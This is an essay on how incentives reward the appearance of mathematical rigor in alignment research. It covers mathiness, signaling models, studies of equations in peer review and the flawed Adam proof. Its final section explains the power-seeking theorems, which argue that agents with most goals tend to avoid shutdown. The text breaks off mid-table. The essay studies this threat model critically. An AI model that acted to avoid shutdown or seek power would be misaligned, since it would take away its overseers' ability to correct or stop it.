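# Incentives that reward the appearance of rigor in AI alignment research

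## What mathematics adds to an argument, and how it can mislead

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend, and to keep very capable systems from doing serious harm. Much of it is experimental work in which researchers train a model, probe it and measure its behaviour. Another part, conceptual alignment research, relies on argument, definition and proof, with few or no experiments. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), a post on a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, divides the field in roughly this way. Typical conceptual projects try to define agency mathematically, to work out how confident an ideal reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved, or to describe a way training could go wrong that nobody has yet seen.

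Conference reviewers accept or reject a project's paper, grantmakers decide whether to fund the next one, and forum readers vote. Many of these outsiders cannot easily tell whether a piece of mathematics supports the claim beside it, which gives authors who know this some reason to include mathematics for its looks. Hardly anyone has measured how strong that incentive is in alignment research, and the case for worrying about it starts from theory, much of it borrowed from economics.

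### Why conceptual work is hard to judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sorts research by how other people can check it. Some work aims to improve a clear metric, such as a model's error in predicting text. People can check what he calls normal science through experiments or formal methods, and he includes mathematics in this category because people have a decent record of settling whether a proof is correct. Conceptual research allows neither kind of check when someone must evaluate it, which leaves "just thinking about it". His main examples are philosophy and futurism, where disagreement is widespread and persistent.

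His use of "conceptual" is narrower than the one above, which includes work built around a theorem. But his own examples of conceptual alignment research include attempts to formalise agency and reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, and those are full of theorems. The boundary between conceptual and other work falls within such papers. A competent reader can check the proof, but whether the object in the definition deserves the name "agency" is a matter for argument that checking the proof can't settle.

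Competent readers are also scarce. Carlsmith notes that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. The results of the research are also a long way off. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out that nobody can safely test whether a powerful system misbehaves by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal. In physics, repeated testing eventually ruled out mistaken ideas like the ether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can rely on the same correction, because researchers might discover an error only by deploying a dangerous system. They argue that at a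 given moment, most of the literature could be wrong and researchers might be unable to tell.

That may be too pessimistic about judgement in general. Carlsmith observes that analytic philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers, and that some speculative alignment ideas have become testable as models improved. But grantmakers usually have to decide what to fund before such tests exist.

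### What a proof settles and what it leaves open

Formalism (definitions, equations, theorems and proofs) can make an argument easier to check. A theorem is an exact claim with stated premises, so a reader who doubts the conclusion has to find a faulty step or reject a premise. Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Honest signaling in academic publishing*, give these reasons for building a mathematical model of how scientists choose journals. They add that a model can help with questions where intuition is a poor guide. One of their results is that slow reviews and fussy formatting rules can do some good, because they discourage authors from sending weak papers to top journals. This sounds implausible in prose, but in the model a reader can find the inequality on which the result depends and decide which assumption to challenge.

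A proof cannot settle whether its definitions and premises fit the world. An invented paper, for example, might study whether AI assistants will check with their users before acting. The paper's agent does not know which of several things its user wants, but it has a probability for each. It can act at once, choosing the single action with the best average value to the user, or it can ask, get a truthful answer, and choose the best action for that answer. Asking never gives a lower expected value, because choosing separately for each case cannot do worse than making one choice for all of them. It gives a higher expected value whenever no single action is best in every case. Suppose the user wants a letter in French with probability 0.6 and in German with probability 0.4, and the letter is worth 1 in the right language and 0 in the wrong one. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.6,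 and asking has an expected value of 1.

The theorem is correct. But suppose a policy brief cites the paper as having shown that AI assistants check with users before they act. That claim is about real products, and it follows from the theorem only with several linking assumptions, which are premises that connect a proved result to a claim about real AI systems. The product must choose as if it were maximising an expected value, and that value must be the user's rather than, for instance, a score for finishing tasks quickly. The product's probabilities must be reasonable, the user must answer truthfully, and asking must carry no penalty. Any of these assumptions can fail while the theorem remains true. For example, if interrupting the user lowers the value by 0.5, asking is worth only 0.5, so the agent sends the letter in French without asking.

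In a passage reproduced in Foss's *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (2014), the Stanford finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer describes how economists can mistake a model's conclusion for a finding about the economy. A researcher, Q, builds a model, and colleagues begin to write that "Q shows that X". This should be shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", but some readers start to treat X itself as a plausible fact. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders answer that every model has unrealistic ones, or that X deserves to be taken seriously until data refute it. This can happen without anyone cheating, since Q may only have wanted to see where the assumptions led. The second defence is especially easy to rely on in conceptual alignment research, where the decisive data may be years away.

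### Mathiness

The economist Paul Romer coined the word "mathiness" for a related fault. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), he defined it as mixing words and symbols, as real mathematical theory does, but leaving "ample room for slippage" between the two, and between theoretical and empirical statements.

Romer's paper came out of a dispute over how to include ideas in models of long-run growth. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others, so a mobile phone design is worth far more in a connected world than in a village. Some theorists assumed price-taking, in which each firm accepts the market price as given. Under that assumption, all of a firm's revenue goes to ordinary inputs such as labour and machines, which leaves nothing to pay for ideas, so discovery has to happen by accident. Romer's own models instead used monopolistic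 competition, in which a firm with partial control over an idea can charge more than its costs and so has a reason to look for new ideas. After about two decades the two camps still disagreed, and Romer accused several defenders of price-taking of supporting their position with mathematics that did not connect to their words.

Paul Romer contrasted the terms "capital" and "location" in two economic models. Robert Solow's "capital", in a 1956 paper, matched a variable in the equations, a series in the national accounts, and machines that anyone could go and look at. In 2010, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott introduced an input called "location" that had no unit of measurement and referred to nothing a person could observe, but they asserted without explanation that a country's supply of it was proportional to its population.

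A subtler case comes from a 2014 paper by Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll, who showed that growth settles at a positive rate, γ, if knowledge starts out distributed in a particular way. That starting point was hard to justify, so they offered another, in which knowledge is bounded at first but new knowledge arrives at some very low rate, β. They called the two "observationally equivalent". Romer found that the growth rate is γ if time runs to infinity before β shrinks to zero, but zero if β shrinks first. People observe an economy at a particular date, so for a small enough β they would see growth near zero. Each calculation is correct on its own, but the claim of observational equivalence requires the two to agree. The assistant paper involved the same kind of unsupported step, but here Lucas and Moll took it themselves.

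Romer did not count honest mistakes as mathiness. Another paper by Lucas contained a flawed proof, and Romer was bothered that no colleague, referee or editor had caught it. He feared a version of the market for lemons, the economists' account of how used-car markets fail. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones pay less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling. In his version, readers who have wasted enough time on mathiness stop checking any mathematics, authors see no point in the hard work of doing it properly, and careful mathematics disappears.

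Anyone can check the algebra, but Romer was a party to the dispute when he attributed the motive to academic politics, and his prediction of a collapse rests on a handful of papers. In a blog post, *My Paper "Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth"*, he worried that mathiness would provoke a backlash against the genuine theory it mimics, and his remedy was not to use less mathematics. Three years later, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) applied the term to machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*.

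### Formal, conceptual and empirical rigor

Part of the confusion comes from the word "rigor", which covers several virtues that need not occur together. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) separate them in *Rigor in AI*. Formal rigor, which they call theoretical, means stating a problem in well-defined notation and proving results correctly. Empirical rigor means comparing a method with enough competing methods, removing its components to see which ones matter, and analyzing the results statistically. Conceptual rigor means using terms that are clear and suited to their purpose. They use "interpretative rigor" for care in moving from a finding to a claim, a step that relies on linking assumptions.

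Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, groups proof and experiment together as ways of establishing knowledge. His account of conceptual rigor is more useful for reading a theorem, because conceptual rigor makes clear what someone is asserting, under what assumptions, and how far the conclusion extends. Nguyen argues that AI has progressed mostly by improving measured performance, but that alignment depends more on clear concepts and scientific understanding. He also notes that methods for formally verifying AI systems either are hard to scale or work mainly where someone can specify correct behaviour precisely. In alignment, producing that specification is a large part of the problem.

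The invented assistant paper is fully rigorous in its formal reasoning. Its conceptual rigor is doubtful because the model treats "asking" as a free and truthful lookup, which is not quite what people mean by checking with somebody. It has no empirical rigor, and the policy brief's readers would learn more from an afternoon's count of how often real assistants ask questions.

These tasks also differ in how easily outsiders can supervise them. Bowkis and colleagues classify proving a result as a crisp task, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, and deciding what a research paper implies as a fuzzy one, where reasonable experts may differ. A busy reviewer will probably check the parts that are easy to verify, or trust that somebody else has. If so, a correct proof can make people more confident in the whole paper, though it justifies confidence only in the result it proves.

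### The theorem as a costly signal

Rewarding theorems can be reasonable even when they contribute little to the question at hand, because they may reveal the ability of the people who write them. The standard model of such signals comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot see how productive applicants are, but can see their education. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2, and a given amount of education costs the first group twice as much as the second. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount costs the less productive workers between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will acquire it. Education in this example teaches nobody anything useful, but it is a costly signal, an act that reveals ability because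 less able people find it harder to perform.

A grantmaker can be in the same position as the employer. For example, a grant might be worth six months of work to whoever gets it, and go only to applicants who have proved a theorem. The proof takes an able researcher two months and a less able one eight. The able researcher gains 6 − 2 = 4 months by applying, while the less able one would lose 8 − 6 = 2 months and so does not try. The grantmaker can then identify the able researcher without understanding the theorem.

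This result depends on the numbers. Both researchers would write theorems if the grant were worth nine months, and neither would if it were worth one. The theorem would also stop distinguishing them if an AI system cut the less able researcher's time to under six months. A harder theorem is not necessarily a better signal. If the less able researcher always needs four times as long, any theorem that takes the able one between a month and a half and six months sorts them equally well. A grantmaker who insists on a five-month theorem therefore learns no more than from a two-month theorem, and the able researcher loses another three months.

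The model also depends on linking assumptions. Applicants must have a fair idea of how long a proof would take them, and grantmakers must actually reward theorems. Whether grantmakers do so is a factual question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

The journal model helps to show how much depends on the difference in cost. Let G be the extra benefit of publishing in a top journal, C the cost of submitting there, and p and q the chances that the journal accepts a good paper and a weak one. Tiokhin and colleagues find that authors send only their good papers when pG > C > qG. If reviewers cannot tell good papers from weak ones, p equals q and no value of C satisfies the condition. But suppose weak papers cost k times as much to submit, perhaps because it is harder to make them look convincing. The condition becomes pG > C > qG/k, which can hold even when p equals q, because the difference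 in cost alone then separates good papers from weak ones. In the grant example, every theorem wins the grant, so p and q are both 1. G is 6 and k is 4, so the condition holds because the able researcher's cost of 2 falls between 6 and 1.5.

Spence noted in a footnote that a signal can be easier to produce for people with more of one productive ability, but not for people with more of another. Theorems are easier for people who are good at proofs. A funder of conceptual alignment research also needs people who are good at choosing problems, and nothing in his signaling model implies that these are the same people. Suppose fifty of a hundred applicants are able provers, and twenty people in each half are working on questions that matter. A grantmaker who funds everyone who produces a theorem gets fifty skilled provers, of whom twenty, or 40 per cent, have chosen well. Choosing applicants at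 random would be expected to give the same percentage.

Awarding grants for theorems could easily do worse than drawing names from a hat. Some questions yield theorems more readily than others, and the important ones may be messier. An able prover who needs two months on a tidy question might need ten on a messy one. If the grant is worth six months of work, the messy question would leave the prover four months worse off, so someone who wants the money would sensibly switch to the tidy one.

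In Spence's signaling model, employers see after hiring how productive people are, and they revise the pay scale if education proves a poor guide. A grantmaker in conceptual alignment research learns quickly whether grantees go on proving theorems, which they probably will, since the signal selects for people who do, but may take many years to learn whether the theorems were worth proving.

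## Do reviewers reward equations?

Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers or funders of alignment research give authors credit for theorems. The nearest evidence is one experiment on readers with degrees in various fields, counts of citations and conference decisions, and two machine learning researchers' criticism of their own and other people's papers.

### An equation that meant nothing

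Eriksson moved in mid-career from pure mathematics to social science, where he suspected that some authors included mathematics to make their papers look more impressive. For the experiment in *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and experience of reading research. He told them that conference organisers often choose between submissions based on abstracts alone, and asked them to rate the quality of the research in two abstracts from 0 to 100.

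Both abstracts came from well-cited papers in good journals. One described food sharing among the Meriam, a people of the Torres Strait. The other described how a criminal record affects the job prospects of black and white applicants. Each participant read both abstracts, one of which, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects" that included a one-line equation. Eriksson adapted this sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for.

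For each participant, he subtracted the rating of the unaltered abstract from the rating of the one with the equation. Half of the participants saw the equation in the food-sharing abstract and half in the other, so a general preference for one study should roughly cancel out. The intervals in this table are calculated from his averages and standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation | 95% interval |
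|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

The equation raised ratings by 4.7 points overall, and the whole gain came from people outside mathematics, science and technology. The 13.9-point gain in "other" fields is based on only 31 people, so the true figure could be much lower. The gain was no smaller among people who had read more than a hundred research reports than among those who had read between ten and a hundred.

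Eriksson did not include a version that announced a model without showing an equation, so participants may have rewarded the promise of a model more than the symbols. A commenter on Language Log's *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames* defended the participants, arguing that authors in some fields deliberately leave details out of an abstract, and that a reader who assumes referees have checked the full paper might reasonably be curious how such a model could fit the subject. That is a fair point, but participants with science degrees had the same reason to be charitable and gave no credit for the added model. Another commenter doubted that anyone takes much care for 50 cents, which is what Eriksson paid for about five minutes' work. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, concluded only that irrelevant mathematics sometimes impresses readers who don't understand it.

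Nobody seems to have published a replication of Eriksson's study. The closest parallel, which Eriksson discusses, is a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues, who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological phenomena. Non-experts found the padded explanations more satisfying, but neuroscientists did not. Eriksson conceded that he had not shown that mathematical training made the difference, because people with science degrees may differ from the rest in other ways.

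The result gives generalist funders reason for some caution. Suppose a grantmaker with a humanities degree scores applications from 0 to 100, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, and the top fifth get money. If an equation added 6.6 points to one applicant's score, that applicant's chance of funding would rise from 20 per cent to about 30 per cent. The real effect may well be smaller, since a grantmaker can read the whole proposal, question the applicant or call a mathematician.

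Eriksson's experiment supports much weaker conclusions about expert reviewers. The participants with the most similar training gave the equation no credit, although the interval allows for a gain of about three points. But the equation was nonsense in its context, so a trained reader could dismiss it on sight. Expert reviewers of machine learning or alignment papers have a harder time spotting a spurious theorem, which an author includes to lend a paper authority although its conclusion does not support the main claim. Such a theorem may be true, meaningful and difficult. To see that it is irrelevant, a reviewer has to compare its premises with the paper's other claims, which Eriksson did not ask participants to do.

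### Citations point the other way

Equations can also deter readers. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading ecology and evolution journals published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received by May 2011, excluding self-citations. Papers received 28 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page in the main text. One more equation per page is a large increase, since the average paper had fewer than one equation for every two pages.

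Fawcett and Higginson classified the citing papers as theoretical or non-theoretical by whether the title or abstract used the word "model" in a theoretical sense. This rough test was right in about 85 per cent of the cases they checked by hand. Citations from non-theoretical papers fell by 35 per cent for each additional equation per page, while citations from theoretical papers hardly changed. Equations in an appendix made no difference. The overall pattern also held among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so biologists were not simply avoiding all mathematics.

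Several scientists objected. Fawcett and Higginson had assumed that equations have the same effect in every journal, and Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, dropped that assumption. He estimated that in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, each extra equation per page multiplied citations by 2.1. He added that biologists may be less interested in theory than in data, and that citation counts cannot distinguish this from a dislike of equations. Fernandes (2012), in *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, objected more generally that a correlation does not show what would happen if authors removed their equations, since the papers might become unintelligible and still not be cited.

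In physics, Jonathan Kollmer and colleagues found no correlation between equations and citations in 1,000 papers from *Physical Review Letters*, according to *Physics World*. Kollmer's group had judged this from graphs. In *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, Higginson and Fawcett (2016) fitted a statistical model to the same data and found 6 per cent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) replied in *Reply to Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’* that such trends cannot reliably be attributed to mathematics. If the effect exists in physics, it is much weaker than in biology.

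None of this contradicts Eriksson. His participants could admire an equation without using it, while a biologist who cites a model has usually had to get some use out of it. Also, all 649 papers had already passed review. If referees favoured equations, some weaker papers would have been published because of their mathematics and then attracted few citations, which could produce the pattern that Fawcett and Higginson found. Their data contain no rejected papers, so they cannot show whether this happened.

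### Advice from a postdoc

People in machine learning have long believed that reviewers like equations. *From Zero to Hero* (2023), a spoof paper, offers an algorithm for making simple equations look complicated so that authors can satisfy reviewers at leading conferences. The joke relies on readers knowing this belief, but it doesn't show that the belief is true.

Lipton and Steinhardt report that early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced postdoc told him that a paper he was writing needed more equations. The postdoc was describing the system without endorsing it: equations tend to persuade reviewers that a paper has technical depth, even when the equations are hard to decipher.

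Jacob Steinhardt went further and named a paper of his own. His 2015 paper with Percy Liang proposed a learning algorithm and included a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains". A strong Doeblin chain is a random process that at every step has some fixed chance of restarting regardless of its current state, which makes it settle quickly into a stable pattern. Lipton and Steinhardt later judged that the discussion had limited relevance to the algorithm but might give readers a sense of theoretical depth. People seldom volunteer such criticism of their own work, so it deserves some weight. But Steinhardt did not say that he had included the chains for that purpose, and he had no way of knowing whether they swayed a reviewer.

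Other authors take their theorems from earlier work. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems. Researchers often cite it to excuse methods without guarantees, although it does not rule out methods that have them.

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship", Lipton and Steinhardt were open about how little their examples could prove. They wrote for a workshop that had asked for debate, and they drew mainly on their own papers and those of well-known researchers, to avoid singling out students who could not easily respond. They also labelled their account of the causes as speculation. The field had grown quickly since about 2012, leaving fewer experienced reviewers for each submission. Newer reviewers might be more easily fooled by a spurious theorem, and overworked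 veterans might rely on a checklist. A reviewer might also let a flawed argument through because the experimental results were strong, knowing that the authors could send the paper elsewhere unchanged. On this account, a spurious theorem can get through review because no one has time to object to it, even if no reviewer admires it.

Lipton and Steinhardt mostly suggest questions for authors and reviewers to ask themselves. Authors should ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working, which helps show whether a theorem is there for insight or for the reviewers. Reviewers should ask, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" A reviewer who would have rejected the same paper without its irrelevant theorem is rewarding the appearance of rigor. Lipton and Steinhardt also wanted more surveys that strip out exaggerated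 claims, and room at conferences for papers that criticise other work.

Early readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's draft worried that its standards would slow the field down. For example, the breakthrough 2012 paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some turned out to be unnecessary, but waiting for those expensive tests might have done more harm than good. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted the point, but replied that meeting their standards usually takes a few extra days, and that researchers should break them if an idea can't be shared otherwise.

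### The theorem in the Adam paper

The most famous theorem on their list is about Adam, an optimizer, or procedure for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented it in 2015 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. At each step, an optimizer uses the gradient, the slope of the error with respect to each parameter, to change the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. Adam also keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradients and divides the step by the square root of that average, so that large gradients do not cause enormous steps.

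The theorem was about a game. In each round t the algorithm picks a point xₜ and then learns a loss function fₜ, which is convex, meaning roughly that its graph is bowl-shaped and has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Regret after T rounds is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single point chosen in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

According to the theorem, Adam's average regret, R(T)/T, shrinks to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. In the long run, Adam would do about as well per round as someone who had known the best single point from the start.

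Adam's users train neural networks, whose error surfaces are not convex. To apply the theorem to their problem, they must assume that good behaviour on convex surfaces carries over to non-convex ones. The case for Adam rested on its strong experimental results, and Lipton and Steinhardt called the theorem "perhaps unnecessary" in an applied paper of this kind.

It was also false, as Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018) showed with a counterexample that takes a few lines of arithmetic. Let x be a number between −1 and 1, and let the losses cycle through 3x, −x and −x. They add up to x over a full cycle, so the best fixed choice is −1. The gradients are 3, −1 and −1. An optimizer that simply steps against the gradient moves down by 3 units and up by 2 in each cycle, so it drifts towards −1 as it should.

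Now suppose Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, is made up of 10 per cent of the old value and 90 per cent of the latest square. (This version leaves out momentum, another of Adam's features, as the theorem allows.) Once the cycle has settled, v is about 8.21 after the large gradient, then 1.72 and 1.07 after the two small ones. In units of the step size, Adam moves down by 3/√8.21 ≈ 1.05, up by 1/√1.72 ≈ 0.76 and up again by 1/√1.07 ≈ 0.97. The net movement is upward by about 0.68, so x drifts to +1, the worst point. There Adam loses 1 in every cycle, where the best choice would have gained 1, and the average regret stays at about two-thirds per round however long the game lasts. Adam drifts the wrong way because the large gradient, which carries the important information, immediately increases v and so reduces its own step.

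With the long memory most people use, v barely changes within a cycle and Adam moves the right way in this example. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings in the usual range, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not approach zero.

People had little reason to stop training networks with Adam, because the correction didn't change the experimental results. Lipton and Steinhardt took the case as evidence that the practice is ubiquitous, but one paper can't show that. It is also not known why Kingma and Ba included the theorem. The case does show that a leading conference accepted a paper with a faulty proof, and that nobody published a refutation for about three years, even though the paper was widely read.

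### Does mathematics predict acceptance?

Conference records can at least show whether papers with more mathematics get in more often. *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (2018) describes programs that predict decisions on papers from ICLR 2017 and from the preprint server arXiv. The features that helped the predictions most included a large number of theorems or equations, an appendix, and, for ICLR, the phrase "state of the art" in the abstract.

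In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, Jung, Pyeon and colleagues (2025) examined more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Among 8,624 papers from 2025, those with more equations and tables received higher scores for their contribution. They capped the equation count at ten to limit errors in reading the files, so they could not distinguish a paper with a dozen equations from one with a hundred. They state that their results are correlational, but they still advise researchers with low-scoring papers to write concisely "with tables/equations". This is close to what the postdoc told Lipton. If enough researchers follow such advice, reviewers will learn less about a paper from its number of equations than they do now.

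The most recent study, *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), gives mixed results. It fitted simple statistical models to two collections of papers, each half accepted and half rejected. In the arXiv collection, which covers several conferences, the density of mathematical notation was the second-strongest predictor of acceptance, after the length of the paper. With the other features held equal, a paper one standard deviation above average in notation density had about 1.2 times the odds of acceptance of a paper with average density, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 55 per cent. In the ICLR collection, notation density was not among the five strongest predictors.

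The ICLR data are more trustworthy than the arXiv data. ICLR publishes its rejections, but arXiv does not record whether a conference rejected a paper, so Konan and colleagues had to infer it. They counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings, though some of those papers may never have been submitted. The accepted papers in the arXiv collection were often uploaded after review, so authors could have added mathematics that the reviewers never saw.

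Konan and colleagues also trained larger models to predict decisions from pictures of the pages. When they shrank a whole ICLR paper into one small image, accuracy fell only from 68.3 to 66.1 per cent, although the underlying model could read back only about 30 per cent of the text instead of 80. This suggests that a paper's appearance is of some use in predicting decisions, though careful authors may simply produce both better research and better-looking pages.

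In all three studies, authors who write many equations may also work on different subjects, have more training or spend longer on their papers, and reviewers may be rewarding any of these. To isolate the effect of a theorem, somebody would have to repeat Eriksson's experiment with conference reviewers, sending some of them a paper with an irrelevant theorem and others the same paper without it. Until then, authors have to rely mostly on their own acceptances and rejections, which are a poor guide. Konan and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in which a second committee would have rejected roughly half of the papers that the first accepted. An author who adds a theorem to a rejected paper and then gets it accepted may well credit the theorem, even though a different committee might have accepted the paper without it.

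### The case for asking for theorems

Reviewers may have good reason to ask for theorems, because exact claims are easier to refute. The Adam theorem shows this as clearly as it shows the opposite danger. Kingma and Ba had stated precisely what Adam would do, so a repeating sequence of three losses was enough to prove them wrong, and researchers learned something about how the method can fail.

The inventors of batch normalization, another popular technique for training neural networks, said in 2015 that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes during training in the distribution of a network's internal signals. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the inventors never specified how to measure these changes. Later authors repeated the explanation as a well-known fact, and although some research suggests that it is mistaken, there was no exact statement to refute. Lipton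 and Steinhardt found similar vagueness in a paper on why neural networks are hard to train, which borrowed from physics the claim that in high dimensions nearly all local minima are about as good as the best one. They could not tell whether this meant that the gap is small in typical cases or that it disappears as the number of dimensions grows, and they wanted a formal statement.

In *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, a reply to Fawcett and Higginson, the biologists Chitnis and Smith (2012) recalled that Smith had once helped to publish a model of malaria immunity expressed entirely in analogies. They had never managed to translate it into a formal description, and they called it essentially useless for further work.

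In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn warned that speculative mathematics goes astray without proofs to correct it, and that later researchers hesitate to build on results when they cannot tell which are reliable. If the first person to guess a result takes all the credit, nobody has much reason to prove it. In mathematics a proof settles the claim in dispute, but in alignment it usually settles only part of the claim, though that may be the only part a reviewer can check.

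These arguments support asking for a theorem when the main claim depends on one, but not in every paper. A reviewer can tell which case applies by asking the authors what else in the paper would have to change if the theorem were false. Very little would have had to change in the Adam paper. If a paper's main results are theorems, as in the one on power-seeking that NeurIPS published, nearly everything would have to change, and a reviewer should spend most of their time on the definitions and premises.

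Where authors put the proofs matters too. Fawcett and Higginson suggested moving some equations to an appendix, where they don't reduce citations. But in the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, they said they would rather see more explanation in the main text. Chitnis and Smith objected that authors explain their equations less carefully in an appendix and that reviewers are less likely to check them there. In both collections that Konan and colleagues studied, papers that referred to their appendices more often were more likely to be accepted.

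## The power-seeking theorems

The power-seeking theorems make precise an informal argument about why a capable AI system might be dangerous. Almost any goal gives a robot a reason to stay on, because it cannot fetch coffee, win at chess or look for a cure for cancer once it is switched off. Money, computers and other resources also help with most goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same means. Stephen Omohundro made the argument in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun replied that people were attributing human drives to machines, which have not evolved to fight for survival.

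As a doctoral student at Oregon State University, Alex Turner designed agents that lost points whenever an action changed their ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. The agents also avoided damage they had not been told about, such as shoving a box irreversibly into a corner, and he told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that at first he had no idea why. This puzzle led him to the question of when agents with different goals will favour the same actions, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. NeurIPS selected a later version for a spotlight talk in 2021.

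### A formula for power

The setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of decisions made over time. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action in a given state leads to each possible next state. A reward function, R, gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of the agent's rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away adds 0.81. An optimal policy has at least as high a value as any other policy from every starting state.

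Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V∗(s, γ) be the value of an optimal policy starting from state s, and let E stand for the average over many possible reward functions. Then:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E( V∗(s, γ) − R(s) )

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, so the number does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

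Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state it can never leave collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is the average of one draw, or 1/2. An agent that can choose among three permanent end states will pick the best one, so its POWER is the average of the largest of three draws, or 3/4.

### Counting end states

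In a small example world, an agent can go left to shutdown or right to a junction that leads to three other permanent end states, A, B and C. The agent's objective is its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state matters. If the rewards of the four end states, including shutdown, are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each has a 1/4 chance of being the highest. Going left is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, and going right with probability 3/4.

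The result depends on how much the agent values future reward. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next state, so it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the junction, and each is higher half the time.

The symmetry argument does not need random rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Whenever shutdown has the 10, swapping its reward with that of A, B or C creates a goal for which going right is optimal.

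Turner and colleagues call the full set of reassignments an orbit. They say an action tends to be optimal if, in every orbit, at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative. They proved that this holds when the action's branch contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the other branch, after some relabelling of states. For an agent that maximises its average reward, they also proved that at least as many reassignments in every orbit favour avoiding any single end state as favour ending there, if the agent could end up in a different one. Shutdown is usually a single end state in such models, so they concluded that these agents tend to avoid it.

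### Beyond optimal policies

Real trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result does not depend on optimality. The paper considers any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, which could be a reward function or just a number. Such a procedure is retargetable away from shutdown if rearranging the setting can redirect it to something else. Suppose every setting that leads to shutdown has n rearrangements that lead elsewhere, and no two shutdown settings share any of these rearrangements. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings lead elsewhere as lead to shutdown. In the small world n is 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

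An agent that chose the end state with the lowest reward would also go right in 18 of the 24 cases. An agent that ignored its rewards and picked an end state at random would go right three-quarters of the time. Neither agent wants power in any ordinary sense. They go right because more of the end states are on the right and because their way of choosing gives shutdown no special treatment.

Turner and Tadepalli contrast these agents with a "stubborn" procedure that makes the same choice whatever its setting. If that choice is shutdown, the procedure is not retargetable and the theorem does not apply. Developers who want a system that always accepts shutdown are trying to build something like this. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that progress will instead lead to more retargetable systems, because a useful general-purpose agent is one that people can direct towards many different tasks.

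### The missing premises

It takes several linking assumptions to get from these papers to the conclusion that advanced AI systems will resist being switched off, and the later paper removes only some of them. A policy brief might still cite the papers as having shown this.

| What the claim about real systems needs | 2021 theorems | 2022 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts optimally and can observe the whole state of the world | An assumption | Not needed |
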